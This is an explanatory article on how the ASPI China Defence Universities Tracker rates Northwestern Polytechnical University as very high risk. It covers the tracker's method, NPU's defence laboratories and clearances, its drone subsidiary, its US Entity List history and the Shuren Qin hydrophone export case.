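# The ASPI China Defence Universities Tracker's assessment of Northwestern Polytechnical University

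## What is the tracker, and how does it rate a university?

The China Defence Universities Tracker is an online database of Chinese universities, military academies, security-service colleges and arms companies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank owned by the Australian government, launched it in November 2019. ASPI rates each institution as low, medium, high or very high risk, based on how close it is to China's military and security agencies.

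Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU), in Xi'an, has the highest of these grades. According to China Daily's *Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2019), it was founded in 1938, moved to Xi'an in 1956, and specialises in aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering. NPU is also known for its drones, as ASPI noted in an earlier, free version of its entry. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, keeps that version in structured form.

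### Military–civil fusion and the Seven Sons

ASPI built the database around China's policy of military–civil fusion. Joske (2019) defines this in *China Defence Universities Tracker*, the report that accompanied the launch, as the Communist Party's policy of maximising links between the military and the civilian sector to build economic and military strength. President Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007. His successor, Xi Jinping, raised it to a national strategy and personally oversees the commission in charge of it. Joske acknowledges that many countries draw on universities and private firms for their armed forces, but cites the scholar Lorand Laskai, who calls the Chinese effort "more far-reaching and ambitious in scale" than the American one. He also cautions that barriers remain between the military and the rest of Chinese society, although the policy is breaking them down in many universities.

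The Chinese agency that protects classified information at universities divides defence research among three kinds of organisation. State-owned defence conglomerates run large projects and bring equipment to production, specialised institutes solve technical bottlenecks and develop key components, and universities do research at the frontier of the technology.

NPU answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Most of MIIT's work is civilian, such as regulating telecommunications, software and electronics manufacturing. But it also oversees the defence industry through a subordinate agency, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), which is responsible for areas including nuclear weapons, aircraft, ships and military electronics. In 2008, the newly created MIIT took over many of the functions of an older defence commission,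 COSTIND, along with its universities.

Chinese and foreign writers call these seven universities the Seven Sons of National Defence. Besides NPU, they are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024), a Harvard Kennedy School paper, traces the group to 1961. NPU was an original member, and two of the other original members have since been replaced. An industry ministry runs these universities because China copied a Soviet system in the 1950s in which each ministry had its own specialised colleges. A 1999 reform transferred most of these colleges to other bodies, but not the Seven Sons.

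Murphy finds that in practice MIIT's supervision covers at least funding, senior appointments and high-level guidance. NPU's yearbook for 2014 records a January visit by a deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department to look into the university's research, and a June meeting on new appointments that involved the ministry's personnel department. Murphy found only one Chinese primary source that puts the seven universities directly under SASTIND, as some English-language accounts do. All the others name MIIT. Still, SASTIND stated publicly in 2016 that it concentrates its support for higher education on these seven, though it is unclear what that support consists of.

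Joske thinks it is more accurate to call the seven "defence universities" than "civilian universities". Each year, more than 10,000 of their graduates join the defence research sector, which is just under 30% of those who find jobs. Roughly half of the universities' research spending goes to defence.

SASTIND reaches other universities through "joint construction" agreements, under which it helps a university's main supervisor develop defence laboratories and courses. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities, 57 of them signed in the five years before the tracker's launch. Joint construction agreements can mean several things, because, as Murphy points out, the practice began in Guangdong in the early 1990s as an education reform, and the ministries of agriculture and health have used it too. NPU has a more direct tie to the ministry that oversees the defence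 industry.

### Why ASPI built it, and from what

The tracker grew out of an earlier ASPI study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Joske (2018), in *Picking flowers, making honey*, counted more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers whom the PLA had sponsored to study abroad since 2007. Dozens had obscured their military affiliation, and some claimed to come from academic institutions that did not exist. A year later ASPI turned to civilian universities, where military ties are harder to see and more common than outsiders might suppose. *China’s military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, says the first project "described a problem" and the tracker "aims to be part of the solution".

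ASPI thought universities knew too little about their Chinese partners. Joske argued that researchers can usually judge what a technology might be used for, but that their universities lack the expertise to assess a foreign institution. He told Times Higher Education that much of the information about Chinese universities' defence links was "relatively inaccessible". Language is one obstacle, and official translations can also obscure defence links. A "national defence key discipline laboratory" often appears in English as a "fundamental science" laboratory, and the Ministry of Education's defence laboratories carry only the label "B-category" or no label.

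Joske built the database in 2019 with Charlie Lyons Jones, Samantha Hoffman, Elsa Kania and Audrey Fritz. Emily Weinstein checked facts, and the US State Department provided funding. The team worked mainly from the Chinese-language web pages of universities and government agencies, and also used media reports and foreign government websites. Much of the evidence therefore comes from what Chinese institutions have published about themselves in laboratory pages, staff biographies and reports on graduate employment.

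The team tried to archive every online source with the Wayback Machine and archive.today, and some of the key Chinese pages went offline after the tracker launched. ASPI keeps the dead links, with a footnote, because some are the last public trace of sensitive details such as a university's clearance level. Readers without an archived copy now have to rely on ASPI's account of those details.

### How ASPI arrives at a grade

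The tracker includes institutions with military or security links, or with a known connection to espionage or human rights abuses. They are not a representative sample of Chinese higher education, so a low grade does not describe a typical Chinese university.

Analysts then collect risk factors for each institution. ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), which is also the public method page, lists the number of defence research topics and defence laboratories, the level of partnership with the defence industry, the type of government agency in charge, known examples of espionage or other alleged misconduct, and "similar factors".

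The research topics are fields that SASTIND has approved at a given university as "disciplines with national defence characteristics", such as armament technology or materials science. ASPI found more than 400 of them in 2019. According to ASPI's public September 2025 profile, *Harbin Institute of Technology*, MIIT and SASTIND have since capped each of 53 designated universities at ten recognised topics. Harbin's count fell from 47 to ten, but ASPI notes that the university regrouped the 47 fields without cutting any. The count can therefore fall without any change in the research, and it no longer distinguishes very large programmes from moderate ones among universities at the cap.

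ASPI looks mainly for three official classes of defence laboratory. National defence science and technology key laboratories, which the PLA and SASTIND supervise together, have the most money and prestige, and ASPI found 39 of them in civilian universities. It also found 36 national defence key discipline laboratories, which rank lower, and 53 defence laboratories under the Ministry of Education. ASPI also counts some laboratories outside these classes. For example, Harbin's ten "major defence laboratories" include two state key laboratories, one for welding and one for robotics, whose names do not mention defence.

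Partnership with industry includes joint laboratories, cooperation agreements and the role of the conglomerates, which help to supervise nine universities. ASPI's *Help & Support* is more specific than the method page about the supervising agency, and lists "supervision by China's defence industry ministry" as a factor. NPU and the other six "Seven Sons of National Defence" meet that condition by definition.

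The misconduct factor covers allegations as well as proven cases. In 2019, ASPI linked at least 15 civilian universities to espionage, export-control violations, or US government listings as aliases for China's nuclear weapons programme. Four of the Seven Sons were implicated in espionage or export-control violations.

ASPI enters all this in what it calls an "extensive matrix" and calculates the grade from it. The method page names factors but gives no weights or thresholds, though ASPI invites readers to get in touch for more information. An outsider cannot recompute a grade, tell whether a single factor could determine it, or see how close a university is to the next category.

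ASPI gives its reasons for each rating in the opening sentence of the university's profile. It says Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, is very high risk because of its top-secret security credentials, many defence laboratories and research areas, presence on sanctions lists, strong ties to the defence industry and links to economic espionage. The method page does not include credentials or sanctions lists among its named rating factors, so they presumably belong to the "similar factors". Security credentials are official clearances for classified weapons work, in three tiers that correspond roughly to top secret, secret and confidential. More than 150 universities held one by late 2017, but ASPI identified only eight at the top tier, including all of the Seven Sons. A government's decision to restrict a university can raise its rating, so such a decision may not be independent confirmation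 of the rating.

ASPI also uses judgement in individual cases. It rated Shanghai University as high risk partly for its strong links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas, which a count of laboratories would not capture. When ASPI takes such additional factors into account, it explains why in the university's profile. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes have profiles but no rating.

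### The grades in 2019

At the launch the database held 159 graded institutions.

| Grade | Number | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 92 | 52 PLA institutions, 20 civilian universities, 12 defence conglomerates, 8 security or intelligence institutions |
| High | 23 | All civilian universities |
| Medium or low | 44 | All civilian universities |

ASPI rated every military body, security college and conglomerate very high risk, so the scale separated only the 87 civilian universities from one another. It gave 20 of them, just under a quarter, the same rating as the PLA's academies and the makers of China's missiles. NPU was one of the 20, because Murphy confirms that ASPI rates all of the Seven Sons very high risk, and the breakdown counts them as civilian universities, although Joske has doubts about the word "civilian". On launch day the Canberra Times blurred these categories, reporting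 that ASPI had identified 92 "Chinese universities" as a very high risk, although 12 of the 92 were industrial conglomerates.

### What a grade means

ASPI bases the grade on an institution's "degree of proximity" to China's military and security apparatus. From proximity it infers a risk that a foreign partner's research or resources might, by accident or by design, serve China's military modernisation or other strategic goals. Unlike proximity, which can be documented, this risk is a forecast, and ASPI attaches no probability to it. Joske's main argument for the inference is that universities with strong military and security links appear disproportionately often in cases of theft and espionage. That is relevant evidence, but known espionage is also an input to the matrix, so the grades cannot be used to test the claim.

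The tracker grades a university as a whole, not its individual researchers or projects. ASPI describes it as "not a tool for profiling individuals or supporting wholesale restrictions", and the named factors do not distinguish an NPU professor with military contracts from a colleague who has none. Joske divides due diligence into two questions, the nature of the engagement and the nature of the partner, and the grade covers only the partner. A joint paper on drone control and a summer language course would therefore carry the same grade. Murphy, who accepts that work with the Seven Sons involves heightened potential risk, also wants universities to weigh the specific project, people and field before they decide.

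ASPI also says the tracker is "not a blacklist" and is "extensive but not comprehensive", so an institution that does not appear may still present a risk, and a profile may omit part of an institution's defence work. The database covers 12 defence conglomerates but not their hundreds or thousands of subsidiaries, and it leaves out private companies that supply the military.

### Versions since 2019

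A university's grade or laboratory count also depends on the edition of the tracker. In May 2021, when the tracker was still free, ASPI updated existing entries and added 15 universities. The Strategist's *How China’s military–civil fusion policy ties into its push for world-class universities* (2021) explains that 11 of these came from a state programme to build world-class universities.

ASPI made its largest revision to the tracker on 17 September 2025 and introduced a paywall at the same time. The Strategist's *ASPI’s China Defence Universities Tracker* put the total at more than 180 institutions and announced new research on partnerships with Russia and with state-owned arms manufacturers. ASPI also updated risk ratings across the database to reflect what it regarded as a greater danger. NPU already had the highest rating, so the update could not have raised it.

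ASPI began updating the tracker frequently in 2026. In April it added a section on research ties with Iran and refreshed its sanctions data from nine government and institutional lists. By July the ASPI home page listed 186 institutions, and in September ASPI added eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau and 16 more institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. ASPI now updates the tracker monthly, and the October and November 2026 updates both added to NPU's profile.

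## What does the tracker record about Northwestern Polytechnical University?

Only subscribers can read ASPI's current profile of NPU, but CIRCL holds a copy of the free version that preceded the September 2025 relaunch. The copy is in the library of MISP, a platform security teams use to share information about threats. It contains ASPI's description of the university, its supervising agency, its research topics, and lists of its laboratories and subsidiaries. It has no fields for the risk rating, security credentials, sanctions or espionage. Joske's 2019 report and press coverage of the tracker's launch supply some of the missing information.

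ASPI, which abbreviates the university's name as NWPU, calls it "heavily engaged in military research" and names aviation, space and naval technology as its main fields. The university is also open about its military role, though the details are harder to find. It says on its research portal that it has "dedicated itself to national defense", and on its main English website it takes credit for "strong support for the development of weaponry and equipment".

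### Thirteen laboratories

ASPI lists 13 laboratories at NPU, most of them in the three official classes it looks for. The laboratories' English names don't reliably indicate their status.

National defence science and technology key laboratories have the same rank as China's state key laboratories. By 2009, the government had set up 74 of them in universities, defence conglomerates and PLA units. Regulations from 2003 gave control of them to SASTIND's predecessor and the PLA's General Armaments Department. Reforms in 2016 dissolved that department, and Joske could not establish exactly how the military's supervision of the laboratories changed.

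National defence key discipline laboratories date from about 2007. NPU says one of its own, for space biology, was in the first batch.

Joske says the Ministry of Education's defence laboratories had not been studied before. Shandong University, which hosts three of them, says they exist to expand China's own defence technology, train defence scientists and support academic exchange in the field.

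The name of NPU's drone (UAV) laboratory shows how the defence label can disappear in translation. ASPI gives two Chinese names for the laboratory: 无人机特种技术国家重点实验室 ("state key laboratory of special drone technology") and 无人机特种技术国防科技重点实验室, which replaces *guojia* ("state") with *guofang keji* ("national defence science and technology"). The entry's English name, State Key Laboratory of UAV Special Technology, matches the first. Joske gives another English version, National Key Laboratory of Science and Technology on UAV, which keeps "science and technology" but drops "defence". NPU also omits "defence" on its English website, where it says it has the first "National Key Laboratory" in China's drone field. A foreign researcher who reads only English could easily take the laboratory for a civilian one.

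Ten of the 13 laboratories have "national defence" in at least one of their Chinese names, but only two have it in their English names. The table groups the laboratories by the class their Chinese names indicate.

| Laboratory, as ASPI lists it in English | Field | Named partner |
|---|---|---|
| **National defence science and technology key laboratories** | | |
| State Key Laboratory of UAV Special Technology | Drones | None |
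| State Key Laboratory for Underwater Information and Control | Underwater signal processing and control | 705 Institute, China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation |
| National Defense Key Laboratory of Torpedo Guidance Technology | Torpedo guidance | 705 Institute, China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation |
| Science and Technology on Thermostructural Composite Materials Laboratory | Composites for very high temperatures | None |
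| Science and Technology on Combustion, Internal Flow and Thermo-structure Laboratory | Solid-fuel rocket motors | China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation |
| State Key Laboratory of Aerodynamic Design and Research | Aerodynamics of wings and blades | None |
| **National defence key discipline laboratories** | | |
| Fundamental Science on Aircraft Structural Mechanics and Strength Laboratory | Aircraft structures | None |
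| New Concept of Jet Propulsion Technology Key Laboratory | Jet propulsion | None |
| Key Laboratory for Space Biosciences and Biotechnology | Simulation of biology experiments in space | None |
| **Ministry of Education defence laboratory (B-category)** | | |
| Key Laboratory of Information Fusion | Combining data from several sources | None |
| **Outside the three classes, or class unclear** | | |
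| National Key Laboratory of Aerospace Flight Dynamics | Spacecraft flight | Beijing Aerospace Control Center |
| State Key Laboratory for Solidification Processing | Solidification of materials | None |
| Precision Forging and Ring Rolling Technology Innovation Center | Metal forming | None |

The total may be 12 instead of 13, because ASPI was unsure whether the torpedo-guidance laboratory still existed and thought its name might be another title for the underwater information laboratory. NPU set up both with the 705 Institute, whose director headed the torpedo laboratory. If they are the same laboratory, it has a much more specific military purpose than "underwater information" suggests.

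The combustion laboratory's defence title in Chinese begins with the words for "solid rocket motor", a technology used in both missiles and space launchers. Its English name and its plainer Chinese name both omit these words, and the English name also omits the laboratory's status.

The solidification laboratory is a weaker case because its Chinese and English names are both those of an ordinary state key laboratory, and ASPI's entry does not explain why it counts as a major defence laboratory. The flight dynamics laboratory's listed names also lack a defence label, but its partner is the Beijing Aerospace Control Center, which ASPI describes as a key organisation in the PLA's crewed space programme. The forging centre has a defence-industry label in both languages, though it is an innovation centre and not one of the three kinds of laboratory.

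Even a clear defence designation is weak evidence about individual projects, because it shows only who approved a laboratory and for what general purpose. A biologist at NPU's space laboratory, for example, may do work with no obvious military use.

### Clearance for secret weapons work

NPU holds top-tier security credentials, known in Chinese as first class. Their full official name is "weapons and equipment research and production unit secrecy credentials".

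Three bodies oversee the credential system, directly or through local equivalents: China's state secrets agency, SASTIND, and the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission (the PLA's high command). A credential lets a university or company take part in classified defence and security projects at the corresponding level. Holders must meet standards for protecting classified research and managing the people who work on it. Military units do not appear to need credentials themselves, but they use them to vet outsiders, and many PLA procurement notices require bidders to have one.

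According to Joske, NPU and the other Seven Sons are cleared to research and produce top-secret weapons and equipment. By 2019 ASPI had found only one other university with this clearance, but there may be more, since some Chinese pages that gave clearance levels have gone offline. By comparison, CIRCL's copy lists Northeastern University in Shenyang, a large civilian university under the Ministry of Education, as having secret-level credentials and one defence laboratory.

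Joske treats a credential as a sign that a university does defence work and of how sensitive that work is. This is reasonable given the requirements for getting one, but the credential covers the whole institution, so it doesn't show how many NPU researchers work on classified projects, or which ones.

### The drone maker and the PLA

NPU also makes military equipment. Its subsidiary, Xi'an Aisheng Technology Group, produces the ASN series of drones, and ASPI identifies the Chinese military as the company's largest customer. Aisheng is also called Xi'an ASN Technology Group and NPU's 365th Research Institute. The last name sounds like an academic department, so someone screening a visiting researcher could miss the connection to an arms supplier.

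ASPI notes that Aisheng once claimed to produce 90% of China's drones. The claim is undated, and a manufacturer has an interest in overstating its market share, so it is weak evidence of the company's current position. The entry lists one other subsidiary, Bright Laser Technology, but gives no details of its work. Its Chinese name indicates that it is an additive manufacturing (3D printing) company.

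ASPI describes NPU as the only Chinese university with a defence laboratory for drones. The laboratory received more than ¥420 million (A$87 million) between its founding in 2001 and Joske's report in 2019, or about ¥23 million a year. That is slightly more than the yearly average for NPU's 34 officially recognised defence disciplines combined, which received ¥99.1 million under the 2006–2010 five-year plan, or about ¥20 million a year.

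NPU's underwater research also includes unmanned vehicles. On its English website, the university mentions a vehicle modelled on a manta ray and credits an unnamed "underwater unmanned system" with helping to forge "powerful tools for the nation".

Individual scientists also link NPU to the PLA. Joske cites Pan Quan, an NPU expert on automatic target recognition, software that picks out objects such as vehicles or aircraft in sensor data. According to a biography on NPU's website, Pan sits on three PLA expert advisory committees. The names of two are partly redacted because of their sensitivity. Joske says hundreds of scientists at the Seven Sons serve on such committees. One Chinese study estimated that more than half of the academics at these universities had taken part in defence projects. By that estimate, a large minority had not, which matters when assessing a particular NPU researcher.

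ASPI's entries on military institutions include two further links that were missing from the NPU entry in the old tracker. One is with the Naval Research Academy, which the PLA Navy founded in 2017. Liu Qingyu, a sonar specialist there, spoke to NPU students and academics in 2018 about problems facing the coastal defence industry and suggested research topics in marine acoustics. Liu has also published papers on acoustics with NPU scholars. The lecture and joint papers are more significant at NPU than they would be at most universities because NPU already has a laboratory for underwater signals.

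The other link is with the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, a military institute in Xi'an that ASPI believes probably supports nuclear weapons research. ASPI lists NPU as one of the institute's partners but doesn't name a project or a date. The partnership could concern electronics, materials or control engineering, all of which the institute studies, so it is not evidence that NPU works on nuclear weapons.

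### Graduates and research money

Of NPU's 2017 graduates who found jobs, 41.25% went to work in the defence sector, compared with an average of just under 30% for the Seven Sons. The Canberra Times reported that NPU's share was the highest of the seven, but wrote that 41% of the university's graduates worked in defence, although the figure excludes graduates without a job, including those who went on to further study. The comparison between universities mixes years, because Joske had 2017 figures for NPU and Harbin Engineering University and 2018 figures for the other five.

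The figures come from the universities' own employment reports, which can define the defence sector broadly. In Harbin Institute of Technology's report, it includes defence conglomerates, the nuclear weapons programme, SASTIND, some component suppliers and the Seven Sons. It also includes the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, which makes airliners. If NPU used a similar definition, its 41.25% would include graduates who design passenger aircraft or stay on to teach at NPU. This could noticeably raise the figure for an aeronautics university. Still, definitions alone can't easily explain the gap between NPU's figure and the 2017 figure of 16.4% for the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, a defence-linked university outside the Seven Sons.

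The spending figures are less complete. NPU's School of Mechanics, Civil Engineering and Architecture spent nearly ¥200 million (A$40 million) on defence projects between 2014 and 2018, but ASPI gives no total for the whole university. Beihang University spends about 60% of its research budget on defence, and Harbin Institute of Technology spent 52% in 2018. Neither Joske's report nor the old entry gives an equivalent share for NPU, and it can't be inferred from the estimate that the Seven Sons together spend about half of their research budgets on defence.

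### Why the rating is "very high"

ASPI does not publish the weights in its matrix, but readers can compare NPU's record on each factor with ASPI's free profile of Harbin Institute of Technology, another university it rates very high risk.

MIIT supervises both NPU and Harbin, which have the same top-secret credentials. NPU has 12 or 13 listed laboratories, more than Harbin's ten, which ASPI calls a high number.

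Research topics are harder to compare. CIRCL's copy lists nine for NPU, not counting a Seven Sons tag, while Joske counts 34 defence disciplines under the 2006–2010 plan. ASPI now says that Harbin's old total of 47, from the same programme, mixed degree courses with research fields, so NPU's 34 probably does too. Under the current cap, NPU could have at most ten disciplines, the number Harbin has. The list of nine topics is also incomplete. It includes cyber and biology but no naval heading, even though ASPI names naval technology as one of NPU's three main fields.

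NPU has joint laboratories with a shipbuilder and a rocket maker, and it owns a company that sells drones to the PLA. In the old NPU entry, ASPI mentions "close ties" to shipbuilding and aerospace conglomerates but documents few beyond the laboratories. Harbin's profile is much more detailed, with dated agreements covering most of the big conglomerates. However, owning a military manufacturer is a closer relationship than a cooperation agreement.

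The public copy of the entry leaves two factors blank. The first covers espionage and other misconduct, and the second covers sanctions, including any place on the US Entity List. Joske counted four of the Seven Sons as implicated in espionage or export-control violations, but his report does not state whether NPU was one of them. Court and government records are relevant to both factors, but they are not part of the entry.

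NPU probably did not need a misconduct case to reach the top category. All of the Seven Sons were in that category in 2019, so at least three must have reached it without one. The Canberra Times's report on the tracker's launch supports this. It lists NPU's top-secret credentials, heavy involvement in defence and supervision by MIIT, and mentions covert activity as a reason only for Harbin. ASPI does not name graduate employment or research spending as factors, though both are striking in NPU's case.

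### What ASPI added in 2026

In April 2026, ASPI introduced a section on Iran that covers the Seven Sons, and in October it added more entries for NPU. In the October update, ASPI also recorded links with Pakistan and the completion of a building for NPU's Beijing Research Institute. ASPI does not explain in its public release notes what the Iranian or Pakistani links involve, so assessing them requires the full profile.

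In November ASPI added a Computer Vision and Image Processing Laboratory to NPU's major defence laboratories, again without public details of its class or partners. It also added two projects in Kazakhstan: a joint satellite ground station at NPU's campus in Almaty, and a nanosatellite that NPU launched with Al-Farabi Kazakh National University. At least some of the activity at the campus is ordinary teaching. NPU reports that a Chinese software company, SI-TECH, has equipped a laboratory there to train students to develop AI applications.

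These additions partly reflect which regions ASPI was examining. In October it added Pakistani links to eight institutions, including three other members of the Seven Sons, and in November it added Central Asian links to six universities. The new entries therefore do not show that NPU suddenly expanded its work abroad. ASPI lists the Kazakh projects under "Noteworthy International Collaborations", but an entry there does not necessarily mean that ASPI considers a project military. In Harbin's profile, the same heading includes a laboratory for low-carbon urban regeneration with an Italian university.

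## How well does other evidence support the rating?

The US Commerce Department added NPU to its Entity List on 14 May 2001, 18 years before ASPI rated the university. American exporters need a licence to send specified items to foreign parties on the list. The 2001 decision can't have relied on the tracker, but the two aren't fully independent because ASPI takes sanctions into account in its ratings.

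### The Entity List

The Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Entity List* (2001) added 12 Chinese organisations to the US Entity List. NPU and Beihang University were the only universities among them. Most of the others were research institutes, several of them in China's missile and space industry.

The rule set three levels of restriction. Exporters to Beihang needed a licence for everything covered by US export regulations. NPU was in the least strict group, for which the bureau exempted two broad categories of less sensitive goods. One was EAR99, the residual category for items that are subject to the regulations but aren't individually listed on the Commerce Department's control list. The other was items with control numbers ending in 999.

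Officials were to review licence applications for NPU case by case and refuse any export that would make a "material contribution to the proliferation of missiles". The listing shows that US officials connected the university with missile development, but outsiders can't check their reasons because the bureau did not publish its evidence or name a laboratory or incident. NPU's work on solid rocket motors is an obvious possible reason, though the rule doesn't mention it.

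In September 2016 the Commerce Department extended the licence requirement for NPU to all items subject to US export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016) gives a technical reason for the change, not new evidence against NPU. On the same day, the department removed certain encryption products from the control list, which made them EAR99 items. NPU and 11 other Chinese organisations were exempt from licensing for EAR99 items, so exporters could have sent them the encryption products without a licence. The bureau therefore ended the exemption for all 12.

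An Entity List entry restricts exports, re-exports from other countries and transfers within a country, but it doesn't ban all trade or contact. The items covered can include software and technical information as well as equipment. Co-authoring a paper with an NPU researcher doesn't in itself require a licence, but sending that researcher controlled software or unpublished technical data could. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List*, an explanatory page for exporters, the licence requirement applies in addition to other export controls. The bureau must refuse a licence if any applicable policy requires refusal, even if another policy would allow it.

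A listed organisation can ask in writing to be removed or to have its entry changed. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury considers the request. OpenSanctions, a database that combines official lists from many countries, has a record for NPU that draws on US Commerce Department data.

The record gives ten other names for NPU and 12 addresses. The names include spelling variants such as "Northwest Polytechnic University", which a search for the exact name could miss, and separate sites such as the Beijing Research Institute and Chongqing Innovation Center. But the record merges American and Canadian entries, so an exporter has to check the official entry to confirm that a name is on the US list.

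### The hydrophone case

In 2018, US prosecutors in Massachusetts charged Shuren Qin, a Chinese businessman living in the state, over hydrophones (underwater microphones) exported to NPU without the required licences. They alleged that Qin had sent NPU at least 60 of them in 2015 and 2016 and had hidden the real buyer from the American manufacturer.

Qin pleaded guilty in April 2021 to conspiring to export goods to NPU without licences, and to other offences including smuggling, visa fraud and money laundering. In September 2021 a federal judge sentenced Qin to two years in prison.

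The case supports ASPI's account of NPU in one respect, because a university with laboratories for underwater signals and torpedo guidance has a clear military use for hydrophones. But marine scientists also use hydrophones, for example to record whales, so the purchase alone doesn't show what NPU did with them. Qin's plea is much stronger evidence of Qin's conduct than of the university leaders' conduct, and it doesn't establish that they knew about the missing licences.

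### Drones and laboratories

Evidence from outside the tracker also supports NPU's role in military drones. GovExec (2025), a US publisher that covers government and defence, says Xi'an Aisheng has long been a major producer of drones for the PLA. It also names NPU among the universities that have led China's research on military drones.

The older tracker entry lists Aisheng as a subsidiary of NPU, but GovExec reports that NORINCO, a state-owned arms conglomerate, acquired the company in 2023. The acquisition doesn't undo decades of work for the PLA, and NPU may have kept a stake or a research partnership. But a current assessment shouldn't assume that the university still controls the company.

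GovExec's account also doesn't support treating Aisheng's old claim that it makes 90% of China's drones as current. It describes NORINCO as a growing force in the market and names two other large defence groups, China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation and China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, as major players.

Aisheng's ownership also affects which export rules apply to it. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies in which listed parties own at least 50%. It then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Unless the department has extended the suspension, the rule has applied again since November 2026. Under the rule, NPU's listing would cover Aisheng only if the university had kept a large enough stake, although the company could still face restrictions because of its new owner.

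*China's Defense S&T Key Lab System* (2025), a directory from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, is the closest comparison for ASPI's laboratory listings. It covers the national defence science and technology key laboratories, which appear to include six of NPU's 13 listed laboratories. The institute says China began establishing them in 1991 as its highest-level network of military laboratories. This supports ASPI's decision to treat the designation as a sign of serious defence work, even where a laboratory's English name sounds civilian.

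The institute first published a directory in early 2023, more than three years after the tracker's launch. If both teams identified a laboratory from the same Chinese web page, their agreement would help check the translation but wouldn't be further evidence that the page was accurate. Murphy's use of NPU's own yearbook adds more on supervision.

Much of the other evidence comes from the US government, which also helped pay for the tracker. The Commerce Department, federal prosecutors and the Air Force have different jobs and can reach their own conclusions, but they share an interest in limiting China's military power. NPU's public statements about its contribution to weapons development are valuable partly because they don't come from a rival government.

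### Objections to ASPI's evidence and method

ASPI doesn't publish the weights in its rating matrix, so a critic can reasonably ask whether different weights would have given NPU a lower grade. The weights probably matter less for NPU than for a university near the boundary between two grades.

NPU's security clearance, supervising ministry and defence laboratories all support a high grade, so changing their relative weights would make little difference. NPU might drop a grade if ASPI relied mainly on proven misconduct or raised the threshold for "very high".

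A single grade for an entire university is harder to defend. The ministry's supervision and the security clearance apply to NPU as an institution, but the torpedo and rocket laboratories are weak evidence about researchers in unrelated fields. ASPI accepts that the same rating can matter more for some partnerships than others, and leaves users to adjust for this.

The age of the evidence is a more practical problem. Aisheng has changed owners, and the older NPU entry lists China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation as the parent of the institute that helped set up two underwater laboratories. That conglomerate has since merged into China State Shipbuilding Corporation, a change ASPI added to the tracker in October 2026. The merger didn't end the partnership, but the sale of Aisheng may have changed NPU's role substantially. Readers who rely on the old free entry won't see such corrections.

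If a cited web page has been deleted and no archived copy survives, nobody outside ASPI can check its wording or date. Its removal doesn't make its contents false, and a university might remove a page because it was accurate. Still, this problem weakens the evidence for NPU's top-secret clearance more than the evidence for its supervision by MIIT, which Murphy confirmed from other documents.

The US State Department funded the tracker's 2019 launch, which raises the possibility of bias. ASPI says it produces the tracker independently, under its own editorial standards, but its own assurance isn't enough to rule out bias. Sources independent of ASPI are a better test, and they support several of the important claims about NPU, including that MIIT supervises it and that it has helped develop drones for the PLA. The funding could more easily have influenced what ASPI chose to study. A project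 designed to find military links will naturally cover NPU's torpedo laboratory in more detail than its civilian research, so a reader who sees only the tracker could overestimate how much of the university's work is military.

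## How have universities and governments used the tracker?

The clearest published uses of the tracker are by researchers, think tanks and journalists, who use its ratings to describe universities' Chinese partners. Governments set most of the rules that restrict work with NPU, and they either keep their own lists or exclude universities based on which ministry supervises them.

### What the 2019 report asked for

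Joske wanted universities to consult the tracker before agreeing to a collaboration or accepting a visiting scholar. He proposed that a university should not work with a Chinese institution on any technology that is among the institution's defence research areas. A foreign university could still work with NPU under this rule, but not on drones or torpedoes. He also wanted agreements with Chinese partners to include clauses on ethics, academic freedom and security, so that a university could leave at once if its partner broke them.

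He asked the Australian government to use the tracker in visa screening. It would by default refuse visas to PLA officers, employees of defence conglomerates and members of China's security agencies who wanted to study technology with both civilian and military uses. He recommended closer scrutiny, rather than automatic refusal, for researchers from universities such as NPU. He also wanted public funders, including the Australian Research Council, to check the military links of the people and projects they supported. In 2016 the council had awarded A$400,000 to a project on rubber-based materials that the University of Adelaide ran with the Aero Engine Corporation of China, a main supplier to the PLA.

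These recommendations were not binding, and the foreign rules described below don't show whether Australian agencies adopted the recommendations. The first version of Australia's guidelines on foreign interference in universities can't have been a response to the tracker, because a government taskforce published it shortly before the tracker's launch. Joske advised universities to use the guidelines to review how they managed collaborations.

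The Australian National University (ANU) was one of the first universities to face questions about the tracker's ratings. On the day the tracker launched, the Canberra Times reported that ANU had links with at least five of the Seven Sons, including NPU. Students from these five universities could transfer to ANU after two years if they met its entry and visa requirements, and ANU ran summer schools with the universities. The newspaper didn't report any joint research between ANU and NPU.

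An ANU spokesperson replied that the university needed Defence Department permits for any project with possible military applications, regularly took advice from security agencies, and relied on the Department of Home Affairs to check students applying for visas. These checks already existed, so the reply is not evidence that anyone had begun to use the tracker.

### Who refers to the tracker

ASPI says that government departments, think tanks, media and academic institutions use the tracker, but doesn't name any of them on its help page.

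In Germany, the University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) relays ASPI's announcement of the new edition and notes that access now costs money. It doesn't tell staff to check the tracker or say what they should do about a partner rated high-risk.

*Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (Stoff, Sava and Eads, 2026) treats the tracker as something American universities should have consulted. Stoff, Sava and Eads found nearly 1,800 papers, published between January 2019 and July 2025, that US institutions had written with 45 laboratories the Chinese government designates as defence laboratories. Of these papers, 313 acknowledged US federal funding, which came to at least $943.5 million. That money went to the American side of the research, not to the Chinese laboratories.

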